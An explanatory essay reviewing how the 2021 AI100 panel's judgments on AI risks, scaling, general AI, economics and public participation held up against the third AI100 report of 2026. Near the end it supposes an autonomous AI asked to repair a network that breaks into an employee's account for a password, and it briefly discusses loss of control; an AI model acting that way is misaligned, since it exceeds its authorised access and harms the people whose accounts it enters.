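The panel worried that healthcare staff would swing between distrusting a system and relying on it too much. A nurse who has seen many false alarms may ignore a real one, while a new colleague may follow every alert. The panel noted that algorithms already helped decide who got organs and vaccines, so such errors could be fatal.

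None of these dangers requires very capable AI. A crude hiring tool can discriminate, and an inaccurate medical prediction can do more harm than an accurate one.

### Loss of control

The panel mentioned loss of control only briefly. Near the start of the full answer, it said that losing meaningful control of AI becomes more worrying as systems grow more capable and as society builds them into its infrastructure. It pointed to research on systems that depend less on explicit objectives, because designers can easily specify the wrong one. For example, a system told to maximise the time people spend on a website may learn to show them content that makes them angry. The panel then named machines that could spy or kill on a large scale, before turning to dangers it considered subtler.

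SQ10 contains nothing else on the subject. The panel did not discuss human extinction there or estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the summary AI100 printed at the front of the report omits loss of control.

Publicity for the report made the panel sound more dismissive than it was. According to Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021), the panel "does not envision" superintelligent machines taking over the world. The release then turns to deepfakes and biased algorithms without mentioning the panel's remarks about control.

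### Praise from insiders

Much of the published response in 2021 came from people and institutions with a stake in the report. Brown's release quotes only Littman, a Brown professor, and two leaders of AI100. Horvitz called the report a "milestone" and said it did "a great job of describing where AI is today". Stone, whose committee had commissioned it, called it "a wonderful template" for later panels. Littman presented the report in talks at Stanford and for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Hadfield's own institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, published an article about it, and Brown's student newspaper covered the work of a Brown professor.

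Independent reviews and criticism are much harder to find, and not every citation is independent. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a paper on priorities for AI research and policy, cites the report, but Horvitz and Stone wrote the paper with Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith, who were both on the Standing Committee in 2021. The committee had said that the 2016 report influenced government advisory boards and that teachers used it in AI courses, but evidence that the 2021 report had a similar influence is also hard to find.

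The format may partly explain this. The survey has 14 answers and 17 authors, so critics have no single thesis to attack, and teachers or officials can use one answer without discussing the rest.

Currie received little attention in the response to the report. Brown's release doesn't name her. She appears in the references of *Now, Later, and Lasting*, but only because the entry lists the first 11 of the report's 17 authors and her surname comes early in the alphabet.

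### The end of deep learning's dominance

The fullest check on the 2021 panel's judgments comes from AI100's third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired a panel of 12. Toby Walsh sat on both panels, so the new report is not an outside review, but the new panel had little reason to flatter the old one.

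The 2021 panel's clearest mistake was in its answer to SQ12, which asked whether engineers should build human knowledge into AI or let it learn from data. The question echoes *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods win in the long run because they make the best use of growing computing power. The panel agreed that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, had beaten hand-designed methods in the 2010s. But it thought general methods were now running into limits, including the supply of data and computing power. It wrote that deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end", and expected researchers to return to designing specialised parts by hand.

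Instead, developers made the networks much bigger. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the third panel credited the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, the use of ever more data and computing power. Sutton's argument has held up better than the 2021 panel's answer to it.

The third panel has made a similar forecast. It thinks good new data for scaling is running short and computing for the most advanced models costs too much, so it expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Even if this forecast proves right, it won't vindicate the 2021 panel, because reasoning models still use deep learning.

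It is also too early to assume a slowdown. The third panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said it might continue.

### General AI and mathematics

In SQ5 the panel judged that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems". This is hard to judge because the panel gave no date and people still disagree about what would count as fully general. The panel also thought AI would probably remain "very far from human abilities" unless researchers connected it more closely to the physical world, which is easier to test. The language models that followed learned mostly from text, images and code, and they match or beat skilled people at many kinds of intellectual work. Wooldridge said in November that general-purpose AI tools had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality".

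The panel did at least identify the right technology. It listed three advances towards general AI, the first being self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data. It also named the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. But it underestimated how far these could go without much else.

In SQ3, the panel listed independent mathematical discovery among the challenges that were still open, which was true in 2021. Five years later, according to Smith, the third panel counted mathematics among the fields that AI was already transforming, although people had believed them to be beyond its reach. The 2021 panel did not forecast how long the challenge would stay open, so the later progress counts against the panel less than its answer to SQ12 does.

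### Small economic effects

The panel's answer on the economy has held up better. It found in SQ11 that AI had not yet greatly affected the economy as a whole and had played a very small part in rising inequality, most of which came before companies used much AI. Globalisation, the business cycle and the pandemic had mattered far more.

The third panel also found little sign of AI's economic benefits in national statistics or company returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," it wrote. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who was on the Standing Committee in 2021, made a related point at a Stanford conference. He said he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground", according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice*.

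But investment in AI now matters a great deal to the economy. The third panel called spending on data centres and chips unprecedented and thought it was propping up parts of the US economy. The chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the rise in US share prices in 2025. If investors lose confidence in AI, the economy could suffer serious damage before the technology has raised productivity much.

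Ordinary users may also be gaining more than gross domestic product shows, because it leaves out most of the value consumers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, and by early 2026 this extra value to US consumers had reached an estimated $172 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is roughly half of one per cent of US output, which is large for such a new product but small beside the amounts investors expect to earn.

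The panel's most useful point in SQ11 was its warning that firms might use AI to move income from workers to owners without producing any more, so AI's effects could be serious even while productivity figures looked normal. The panel saw no evidence of this in 2021. The third panel's concern that a few American and Chinese organisations control the most advanced AI makes the warning more relevant, although this concentration doesn't prove that workers are losing out.

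### Why insiders underestimated scaling

Iyad Rahwan, a member of the 2026 panel, thinks the 2021 report was very positive about AI's potential but failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment". OpenAI released ChatGPT 14 months after the report came out. In Humanistischer Pressedienst's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026), Rahwan attributes this failure to the surprising power of scaling. Researchers were used to waiting for new ideas and had assumed that smarter machines would need them, but they could get new abilities by enlarging networks they already knew how to build.

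This explains why progress was fast, but only partly explains why the panel missed it. OpenAI's researchers had published the main scaling laws in January 2020, months before the panel first met, showing that a language model's prediction error falls steadily as the model gets larger and is trained with more data and computing power. The panel also knew what the models could do. It wrote that GPT-3 and similar systems could produce text "often indistinguishable from human-generated text", and it printed pictures of a stained-glass blue strawberry that OpenAI's DALL-E had made from a written description.

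The panel thought the models lacked a deep understanding of what they read, which "fundamentally" limited their use in sensitive work. It had some evidence, because models that did well on question-answering tests did so partly by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. But a model with this weakness can still improve quickly, and the panel seems to have treated a description of the 2021 models as a guide to later ones.

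Few experts did better. The third panel wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026, and expected the next five years to bring as many surprises if the pace continued. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge ended a talk at Stanford on 18 November by asking why the field's insiders had underestimated scaling and what this meant for new forecasts. His own panel warned that its report would be "out of date by the time you read it".

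### A public with little say

The panel's appeal for public involvement is still relevant, mainly because few people acted on it. In SQ6 the panel wanted AI researchers to go beyond "educating or talking to the public" and let people take part. The difference matters because participation could change what the experts do, while education starts from the assumption that the experts are right and the public needs to catch up. Currie has made maps with residents in her own research, so she may well have supported this passage, but this is only an inference.

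Five years later, the third panel found that AI was reshaping billions of lives while the public had "little say" in its development or use. The 2021 panel bears little blame for this, but it addressed its appeal to researchers, and companies now make many of the most important decisions. It also made no one responsible for consulting the public or acting on what people said.

Public opinion has moved far from expert opinion. According to The Decoder's report on the 2026 AI Index, 73% of US experts expect AI to have a good effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. More education might narrow this gap, but the public may have good reasons for its view, since AI experts are less likely to lose their jobs to AI.

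When people get a vote, they can often only reject a proposal. In the week before the third report came out, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin. AI100's plans for involving the public were modest. In *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, Winter (2026) announced a public event at a museum in Bonn to discuss the findings. Discussing a finished report is closer to educating the public, and the 2021 panel wanted to go beyond that.

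Governments have not filled the gap. The 2021 panel saw some promise in new cooperation between countries, but the third panel found AI governance fragmented, with little international agreement. It also found a growing emphasis on national security, which can make participation even harder because governments keep much of their security policy secret.

### Did the panel miss the gravest risks?

The 2021 panel was arguably wrong about the technology but right about its effects on society. Several of the third panel's findings support this reading. It concluded that, because of generated images, audio and video, people could no longer assume that recordings are trustworthy evidence, a problem the 2021 panel had raised about deepfakes. It also thought that existing ethical concerns needed "ever more attention".

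The 2021 panel deserves credit for this, but it was easier than forecasting capabilities because the panel only had to recognise that existing harms would last. Amazon had already dropped its hiring tool, and deepfakes were already circulating.

A less generous reading is that the panel's technical mistake also distorted its list of dangers, since anyone who expects deep learning to stall has little reason to worry about systems too capable to control. The 2021 report's treatment of cybersecurity fits this reading. Its opening summaries mention cybersecurity only as something AI was helping banks to improve. The third panel called it a major area of risk, both because people can abuse AI to attack computers and because powerful AI systems might cause harm. It also wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were emerging.

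The dangers the panel described in most detail were people misusing AI or believing answers they should have doubted. An AI system that can act on its own poses a very different danger. If a company asks it to repair a computer network, it might break into an employee's account to get a password it needs, even though nobody told it to attack anything and the repair may work.

The panel's expectations are only part of the explanation. The Standing Committee had asked for the "most pressing" dangers and had built its charge around AI in everyday life, which favoured harms that people were already suffering. The panel did know about the control problem. In SQ3 it described building machines whose decisions fit "fluid and complex human values and preferences" as an overarching challenge for the field. That is close to what researchers now call alignment. But the panel presented it as an inspiring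 goal, and did not explain in SQ10 what might happen if capable machines arrived before anyone had reached it.

The less generous reading is therefore at least partly right. Even without predicting ChatGPT or changing its own forecast, the panel could have given more space to a risk it had recognised, because a small chance of an irreversible disaster may matter more than a likely but limited harm.

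The two kinds of danger have also turned out to be connected. The Financial Times covered the third report on 18 November under the headline "The Dangers Of AI 'Handoverism'", and described its position that using AI is a collective choice rather than an inevitability. In 2021 the panel mostly feared that people would hand decisions to machines that were worse at making them than they seemed. People now have a better reason to hand over decisions, because machines often make them well, and calling AI "merely a tool" no longer does much to counter that reason.
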